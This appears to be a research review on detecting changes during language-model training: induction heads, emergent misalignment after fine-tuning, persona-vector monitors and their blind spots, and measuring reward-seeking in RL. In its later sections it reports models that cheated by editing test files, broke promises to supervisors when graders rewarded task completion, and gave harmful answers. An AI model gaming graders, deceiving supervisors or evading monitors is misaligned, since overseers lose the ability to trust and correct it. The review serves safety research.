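*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, a model that fills in hidden words in a sentence. Some of its attention heads learn to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. They tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is correct, so guessing scores 50%. In ordinary training, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the grammar score started to climb soon afterwards.

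To test whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the loss that grew with the attention between grammatically connected words. This penalised the structure. Reversing the sign rewarded it. These are the averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
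| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither the structure nor the sharp improvement in grammar appeared. The effect depended on how long the penalty lasted, though Barez and colleagues describe it as a delay. A brief penalty made the structure form sooner and more strongly once it ended. A longer one delayed and weakened the structure, and after a long enough penalty the usual spike never came. Whenever the structure formed, grammar improved afterwards. This is much better evidence that the structure causes the improvement than the original sequence of events, because the researchers changed when the structure formed and the timing of the improvement changed too.

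Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That is a little too strong, since the suppressed models still scored 67%, well above chance, and must have learned some grammar in another way. Rewarding the structure did not raise the grammar score. Across 25 public BERT models that differed only in their random seed, models with more of the structure were no better at grammar.

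The penalty might also harm grammar by limiting the model's access to information, whether or not the model normally uses specialised heads to process that information. To choose between "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", a model needs information from "dogs", and the penalty discourages it from attending to that word when it processes the verb. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have changed something closely related to the structure instead of the structure itself. A run with the same penalty on attention between unrelated words would show how much of the damage comes from restricting attention in general.

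### Training without a reward for copying

The most informative test of induction heads so far comes from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025). They trained models with a billion weights on ordinary text, but left out of the loss any token that a model could have predicted by copying, meaning that it and the token before it had already appeared together earlier in the passage. The models still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data, but were not trained to predict them.

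By step 5,000, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random reached 93.5%, so less training alone does not explain the altered model's low accuracy. Over the whole run, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads became strong induction heads, most of them suddenly. Only one head in the altered model did, and it took 1,800 steps.

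The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks in which copying the examples does not give the answer. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, a model should answer "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The two models acquired the ability at similar points in training.

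This changes what the smeared-key experiment shows. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a passage than early on, and ordinary text repeats itself so much that copying accounts for a large part of the difference. When Şahin and colleagues computed the measure only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared. The jump therefore marks when a model starts copying, which need not be when it starts to learn tasks from examples. A lab that relied on the jump to detect that ability would have missed it in the altered model, which acquired the ability without showing a jump.

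The result is limited because both models did poorly on many of the tasks and the main comparison used only one seed per model, though two more seeds and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. Some weak induction also remained. The experiment shows that models can learn from examples without the sudden formation of many induction heads, but not that induction heads contribute nothing.

### Forked runs

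Training a model again from the beginning is expensive, and it changes everything that follows the intervention. Researchers can instead fork a run by copying one checkpoint several times, changing a single factor in some of the copies, and continuing to train them all. The copies share a history, so any consistent difference must come from the change.

Researchers need several altered and several unchanged copies of the model, because training is partly random. Suppose the unchanged copies form induction heads between steps 6,800 and 7,600. If a single altered copy forms them at step 7,500, the researchers can't tell whether the alteration had an effect. But if five altered copies all form them after step 9,000, chance is a poor explanation for the delay.

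Forks can show whether an intervention works and when. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to tokens that an induction head could predict, during different short windows of training. Early windows delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming, while later windows, such as steps 4,000 to 4,500, made them form faster. Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet (2026) also sped up, delayed or prevented induction by reweighting tokens, in a language model with 3 million weights.

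Chen and colleagues' temporary penalties work in much the same way, because each run lifts the penalty at a different step. BERT models trained under the penalty had their own sudden drop in loss at around step 6,000, as they learned some other strategy. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced worse models, on every measure, than lifting it before or afterwards. This complicates plans to intervene when an alarm goes off, because the alarm would go off close to a transition.

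Forks also show when the outcome of a run is settled. Barez and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which Frankle and others restarted training from various checkpoints, changing only the random noise. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the final weights of pairs of networks. Pairs that split early could have a region of high loss between them, which suggests different solutions, while pairs that split later usually had no such barrier. Before the outcome was settled, a warning sign could not reliably predict which solution a run would reach, because that still depended on the random noise. However, the absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks use the same mechanism.

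### Why gradual learning can look sudden

Singh and colleagues went further than forks by controlling parts of a circuit throughout training, a method they call clamping. From the first step, they supplied the correct output of one or more parts of the induction circuit and let the network learn the rest. Normally, the network guessed between the two labels for a long time and then improved abruptly, over about 200,000 steps. When they supplied the part that records the previous token, the change was still abrupt but took only 75,000 steps. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

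They concluded that the circuit has three parts, which record the previous token, find the match and copy the answer. Each part can improve smoothly if the other two already work, but none is much use alone. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this produces a jump. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, with loss ½(1 − abc)². The pressure on a to grow is then

(1 − abc) × bc

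If all three strengths are 0.1, the pressure is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as much. Starting all three at 0.1 and following the gradient in small steps gives:

| Time | Strength of each part | Product abc | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.49 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.04 |

Over the first half of this period, the loss hardly changes, though every part doubles in strength. If b and c were clamped at 1, a would go from 0.1 to 0.9 in only 2.2 units of time.

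Barez and colleagues attribute the jump in these experiments to the combined effect of many heads. Singh and colleagues found that the heads' contributions add up, but networks they trained with only one working head in the second layer still improved abruptly. So the interaction between the parts of a single circuit explains the jump better.

This is encouraging for early warning in one respect, because the parts strengthen before the loss changes. The timing was also partly predictable. Adding more kinds of character slowed the matching part, while adding more labels slowed the copying part. But the researchers had to know the finished circuit before they could divide it into parts, and they studied a small network on an artificial task.

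### Abilities that fade and heads that change

A model can lose an ability during training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 in which Singh and others trained models on artificial tasks. The models developed in-context learning but later relied on answers stored in their weights instead, and the training loss kept falling throughout. Researchers would have found no sign of the earlier ability if they had examined only the finished model, and would have been wrong if they had predicted its final behaviour from the early appearance of in-context learning.

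A component's function can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that function vector heads matter more than induction heads when language models learn a task from examples. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the capital city". Researchers find them by scrambling the answers in the examples, replacing one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and checking whether the model recovers the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many of these heads had looked like induction heads earlier in training.

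Function vector heads do not all seem to start as induction heads. In Şahin and colleagues' altered model, function vector heads developed and contributed to the tasks even though only one strong induction head ever formed. Induction heads may well turn into function vector heads in ordinary training, but Şahin and colleagues point out that the evidence for this is only correlational.

### What recurs from one model to the next

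Induction heads recur more widely than almost any other known structure. All eight models in *Reading Without a Reader* had them, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98 on a test where a random head would score about 0.01. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and passage length predicts when they form, regardless of model size. A developer knows both numbers before training starts, so an internal warning signal for induction heads would have to improve on that equation.

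Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 use position. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds where the current token last occurred and passes on that position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. A detector for heads that record the previous token would miss this mechanism, but a test that feeds the model repeated random text would catch it.

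For other structures, most of the evidence comes from comparisons that Barez and colleagues and Biderman and colleagues summarise:

| Comparison | What recurred | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and model sizes (Tigges and others, 2024) | The algorithm | The components that carry it out |
| Random seeds (van der Wal and others, 2025) | Most representations, and when they form | A few runs that differed substantially |
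| Random seeds, for telling apart the senses of a word (Rivière and Trott, 2025) | – | The layers that hold the most important heads |
| Hundreds of small models (Li and others, 2025) | A link between certain attention patterns and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | The mechanism a model ended up with |
| Features during pretraining (Inaba and others, 2025; Ge and others, 2026) | Simple features of tokens form before abstract ones | – |

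A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a part of speech. Barez and colleagues add that the direction representing a feature keeps changing for a while after the feature's meaning has settled. A detector fitted at one checkpoint may therefore stop working at a later one, even though the model still represents the feature. The tools used to find features can also cause variation. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can produce different features when they start from different random weights.

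Usually the algorithm and its timing recur in other models but the individual components do not. Şahin and colleagues found one reason. They took activations carrying information about previous tokens from a partly trained model and inserted them into the untrained version of the same model. A few of the random heads then attended very slightly to the correct earlier position, and these heads were among the model's five strongest induction heads at the end of training. Their random starting weights had apparently given them an advantage, which different heads would probably have had with another seed.

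Counting components can also exaggerate how often a structure arises. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined a model that its developers had enlarged during training by duplicating layers. The model's twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, so they were not twelve independent cases of induction developing.

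A monitor that must work on the next model should therefore look for a function, such as continuing repeated random text, rather than a particular head. Researchers can do this for induction because they know exactly what to test. Li and others' result is more worrying for safety because some of their models differed in the mechanism itself. When mechanisms differ, a safety finding about one model may not hold for another trained in almost the same way.

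### From grokking to language models

Many of the most detailed claims about training come from grokking experiments, in which the conditions are very different from those of language-model training. Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition is typical:

| | Modular addition | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 3,800 sums | Billions or trillions of tokens |
| Repetition | More than 9,000 passes before the model generalised | Often a single pass over most of the data |
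| Weight decay | The model did not grok without this or other regularisation | No known rule links it to the arrival of particular abilities |
| Task | One exact rule | A great many skills at once |

Repetition may be the most important difference. A network trained thousands of times on the same 3,800 sums can memorise all the answers long before it generalises. A language model trained mostly on new text cannot lower its loss this way, because the loss is nearly always measured on examples it has not yet been trained on. It can still memorise passages that recur, but its loss curve has no obvious counterpart to the long delay between memorisation and generalisation that defines grokking.

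Barez and colleagues warn about carrying grokking's quantitative results over to pretraining. Their warning applies to the lead times of spectral signals, the entropy level at which a network generalises, and the strong effect of weight decay on timing. The order of events may not carry over either, so researchers cannot assume that a language model would build a general circuit for a dangerous ability alongside a memorised solution, as the modular-addition networks did.

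Explanations of grokking can correctly predict new results in the kind of network they were developed on. Varma and others (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. They predicted that a network which had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on a much smaller dataset, and it did. To apply the same reasoning to a language model, researchers would first have to identify the competing circuits and measure their efficiency.

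Beyond the grokking research, studies of language models, including Chen and colleagues' experiments with BERT, support the broader idea that internal structure can form before behaviour changes. Fine-tuning resembles the grokking set-up more closely than pretraining does, because its datasets are much smaller and developers may use them more than once, but researchers would still have to test whether the same dynamics occur during fine-tuning.

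## Checking for harmful traits during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers study a change that is directly relevant to safety, which training a model to add modulo 113 does not. The runs are also short enough to repeat with many models and datasets.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, asserting, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the code alone can't fully explain the misalignment, and what the code implied about its author seems to matter.

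In this and most later studies, another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and others had selected after seeing interesting answers. The fairer figure is 6%, from the 48 questions they had preregistered.

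Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, did so with both random seeds. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they tried it on, but this is less surprising because their test questions about harm and safety are closer to medicine than to code.

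### How abruptly it appears

The clearest evidence of an abrupt change in the weights comes from Turner and others (2025), who studied models with 0.5 billion or more weights. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, rank 1, the addition can change a layer's output along only one direction, so it is easy to track. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared both in the weights and in how misalignment varied with the scale of the addition.

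Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked, and proposed using that peak as an early warning. Its usefulness would be limited, because a large gradient shows that the model is learning quickly but not whether it is learning something harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein defined the onset by behaviour. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, saved checkpoints about every five steps over 40 steps, and looked for the first significant difference in alignment. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, and then grew sharply. With so few checkpoints, this shows only a large change from one checkpoint to the next, and a larger set of test questions might have detected the difference earlier. When models were trained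 on medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned only about 39% of the task.

The usual scoring can also create a jump in measured misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the AI judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the percentage of scores below 30 mostly reflected how often it chose one particular score. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar problem in models with 70 million and 360 million weights. Their outputs jumped without any abrupt internal change, because the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities is steep in some places and flat in others. In most of the runs that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment grew with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. Fine-tuning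 can make a model misaligned within a few dozen steps, but it is less certain that the change is a phase transition.

### Persona vectors

If misalignment involves a model taking on a different character, researchers might be able to measure the character directly. Runjin Chen and others proposed this in 2025 with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. They extract a vector in four steps:

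1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, and others that tell it to do the opposite.
2. Ask the same questions under both kinds of instruction and collect answers that do and do not express the trait.
3. Record the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer.
4. Average each group and subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose a layer had only two dimensions, and the averages were (5, 4) for evil answers and (2, 0) for the others. The persona vector is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). To project any activation onto it, multiply the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and add the results. Someone monitoring fine-tuning puts the same neutral questions to each checkpoint and compares the projections:

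| Model | Average activation | Projection | Shift from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | 2.2 | – |
| Checkpoint A | (2, 2.5) | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Checkpoint B | (3, 4) | 5.0 | +2.8 |
| Checkpoint C | (5, −1) | 2.2 | 0 |

Checkpoint C has moved further from the original than B, but at right angles to the persona vector, so the monitor shows no change. A model could become harmful in a way that the chosen vector does not capture.

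The same calculation can screen data before training. The researcher runs each training answer through the original model, projects its activations, and subtracts the projection of the model's own answer to the same question. If the training answer has activations of (4, 3.5) and the model's own answer has (1.5, 1.5), the projections are 5.2 and 2.1. The difference of 3.1 suggests that the example would push the model towards the trait. If the activations are instead (3, 0.5) and (2, 1), the difference is only 0.2 and the example would pass.

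Chen and others reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a trait's vector and how much the model then expressed that trait. This is evidence that the measurement is valid, but it was taken after fine-tuning had finished.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested the data screen on a harder case. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to believe 12 false versions of recent news events, using two kinds of dataset. They generated the first by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. They removed the instructions before training. On 11 of the 12 facts, the first kind made the model more misaligned. Persona vectors for dishonesty, hallucination and manipulativeness distinguished both kinds from true data, whereas a standard safety filter flagged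 at most 2.2% of the examples. But the projections onto these vectors were about equally high for both kinds, so the screen detected falsehood without showing how much harm the data would do.

### Watching each checkpoint

The most thorough test of this kind of monitoring comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Before fine-tuning each model, they extracted seven trait directions from it, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured its shift along all seven directions. A statistical model, fitted on runs with four datasets, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these shifts. The monitor raised an alarm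 if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor before testing it on three held-out datasets, so the test was prospective in that sense. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (about four of 217) and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones (about five of 251). It performed far better than the grokking alarms. But the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Two of the held-out datasets made models misaligned and the third did not, so part of the task was to distinguish a few kinds of data.

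The monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the 6% line in 20 of the 24 dangerous runs. That count can include alarms with no lead time, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes the internal signal as arriving at about the same time as measurable misbehaviour. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%, so the monitor needed all seven directions to tell them apart. Under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the shift reached its full size within ten steps, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that such changes in method may require recalibration.

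### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the relevant directions without first choosing a trait to look for. Because they worked at OpenAI, they could examine GPT-4o itself. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features, then ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. They tested each of the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model answers.

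Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most effective, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one, although they had chosen the feature using misaligned models from the same experiments.

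Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misaligned answers first appeared at between 25% and 75% bad data, depending on the subject, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. They suggest using such features as an early-warning system. However, each measurement comes from a separate model that had finished fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but not that it becomes more active before misaligned answers appear within a single run. A model trained on 5% bad data scored 0% on the misalignment test, so a lab would have to decide whether the feature's higher activity was a warning or a false alarm.

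### Whether the direction causes the trait

Steering provides stronger causal evidence than researchers have for most structures that form in training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal.

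Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed them from the model's activations throughout training. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the model may use these directions to represent bad characters in general. Removing them only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so there may be other causes.

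The training method matters as well as the direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers and moved the model towards the persona direction. Full fine-tuning on identical data produced 0.3% and, on their main set of test questions, moved it away. Bad medical advice, by contrast, caused about 19% under full fine-tuning. A monitor calibrated on one method could therefore be wrong about the other. (Steering during training is a different operation with its own risks.)

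The approach also may not work in every model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction that tracks and steers preferences across personas in Gemma-3-27B, but the same methods did not steer them in Qwen-3.5-122B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. A vector for one character might miss this damage.

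These directions seem to form long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and found that they could still steer the finished models. If so, harmful fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model expresses a character it has already learned. That makes monitoring easier, because researchers can extract the direction beforehand, but it also means these studies are about an existing structure changing strength rather than a new one forming.

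### Forecasts before fine-tuning begins

The most useful warning would come before a lab trains anything. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average the activations that a dataset produces in the original model, add a multiple of that average to the model's activations, and ask it test questions. They tried this on data that looked harmless but gave models unexpected preferences. For Qwen3-14B, these are the percentages of answers naming the preferred thing:

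| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast is close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried a range of multiples and used the best result as their forecast, which makes the method look better than it is.

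Nadaf calculated, for each question, how much the first training update on insecure code would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model had shifted on each question at checkpoints up to step 375. Despite the long apparent lead time, this correlation mostly reflects how easily the model shifts on each question under any fine-tuning. An update on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the update on insecure code did, so a lab could not use the signal to decide which dataset to avoid.

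Zhang and colleagues also predicted how the harmlessness of answers after fine-tuning would differ between questions. The activations each question produced before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation. They needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the prediction, so the method is better suited to choosing test questions than to deciding whether to train.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got a simpler signal from the probabilities a model gives to answers. The lower the probability the original model gave to the wrong answers in a dataset, the more misaligned it became after training on them, with correlations above 0.8 in each of four subjects. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on absurd ones. Each correlation was calculated from only a handful of datasets, all containing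 deliberate errors.

The best prospective test uses the training data and the model's earlier behaviour, without looking inside the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI agent read each dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often each kind of failure occurs and how the model behaved beforehand. They fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets not used in the fitting. It ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases turned out badly, and always forecasting 22% would score 0.172, so the improvement is real but moderate. The outcomes were answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what models do in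 open conversation. Any forecast from activations should have to beat this one on the same held-out cases.

### Compared with testing behaviour

A lab can also question the model at every checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein found the last safe checkpoint in each run this way, without examining any activations. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor takes less work per checkpoint because the model doesn't have to write answers and nobody has to grade them. But it first needs calibration runs, some deliberately harmful, with ordinary behavioural tests at each checkpoint. The monitor is therefore worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times, but its benefit for a single run is doubtful.

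The argument for using internal signals is stronger when bad behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in one answer in 1,000, a test of 400 answers has a 67% chance of finding nothing. Misbehaviour can also be hidden. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, on medical advice with different shares of harmful examples. Until the harmful share reached 90%, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice, although its internal readings shifted steadily as the share rose. In Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason first, behaviour and internal readings changed together.

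This is the strongest evidence here that activations can reveal what ordinary tests miss. But when Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers also got steadily worse as the share of harmful data rose, so a second behavioural test would have exposed the problem without access to the model's internals. The internal readings were still valuable because they gave him a reason to doubt the first test.

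### Planted and unplanned traits

Researchers planted nearly all of these traits on purpose, by training on data with one consistent flaw. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that this made their task easier. They already knew which bad behaviour to look for and could produce it readily. They also compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning run, and the bad behaviour was likely to be one of the largest changes. A company's real training data mixes many influences, and an unwanted trait may be a small part of what the model learns.

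Experiments with more natural data have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. At OpenAI, a few steps of training on ordinary human-written data made GPT-4o slightly misaligned but also slightly incoherent, so it is hard to tell whether the model had taken on a new character or was just generally damaged. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and found that, at small and medium amounts of training, most shifts in questionnaire scores for manipulative and callous traits were too small to distinguish from noise.

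OpenAI found one harmful trait that nobody had trained into a model on purpose. An internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request and given no safety training, suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not mentioned it. This trait is much narrower than a toxic character, so a monitor that tracks a direction for evil might not detect it.

A monitor that checks only for known traits can't find unexpected ones. Wang and colleagues ranked features only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But someone would have to read the list and guess which features were dangerous, and confirming the guess by steering would require a test for the behaviour.

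## Checking what reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue

Reinforcement learning (RL) can change what a model aims at even if no one plants a flaw in its training data. The grader scores only the model's answers, so the model can learn to pursue the wrong thing while its answers still look right. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right, which usually led to the coin during training.

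### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

A language model can also learn to aim at the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower and means earning reward by cheating, for example by editing the tests that check a program. A model could learn one such trick by rote without generally basing its behaviour on beliefs about its grader.

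Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a good grader usually rewards what the developer wants. A model that keeps promises only because it expects a reward for honesty will do well on every honesty test it recognises. It may behave differently when nobody is grading, or when it can fool the grader. Training it on more examples of honesty may not help, because it may learn only that this grader rewards honesty.

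### Setting the grader against the developer

To tell the two aims apart, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Describing such a conflict in the prompt doesn't work well. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

They therefore taught models the conflict by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and forum threads. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI model responds, so the model has no response to copy. They need to cover each party's preference because a model may otherwise guess the missing one. When the documents said only that EU law required a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must support the law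 and adopted the style.

The full method compares two copies of the same model:

1. Pick a harmless choice in Python code, such as building a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. Fine-tune one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops.
3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

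If the first copy uses comprehensions more often than the second, the model is siding with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. If the rates are 80% and 50%, the odds are 4 and 1, and the gap is ln(4) = 1.39. A negative gap would mean that the model sides with the developer. The scale makes changes near 0% or 100% count properly, because going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds, just as going from 50% to 67% does.

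To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the method wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this error to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

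A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL until they cheated by editing test files. The shift towards the grader's preferred style, averaged over the three rival parties (users, leadership and EU law), rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit test files.

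### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three style choices and all six pairings of grader, users, leadership and EU law. Each combination of style and pairing needed two fine-tuned copies, for a total of 36 per checkpoint and 144 overall.

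Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. When two other parties conflicted, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This is a useful control because those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

The most worrying result replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

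| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

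The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not cause the lying behind the 87%. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. One explanation is that the model had already assumed its grader rewarded only finished tasks. Either way, its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

The growth was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but mixed on two other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues give a probability of 1.000 that the overall gap increased against each rival. That figure accounts for chance in the sampled answers, but they made only one fine-tuned copy per condition and studied only one RL run, so it is weak evidence that another run would show the same trend. The honesty comparison covers only two checkpoints, and its documents describe situations much like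 those in the test.

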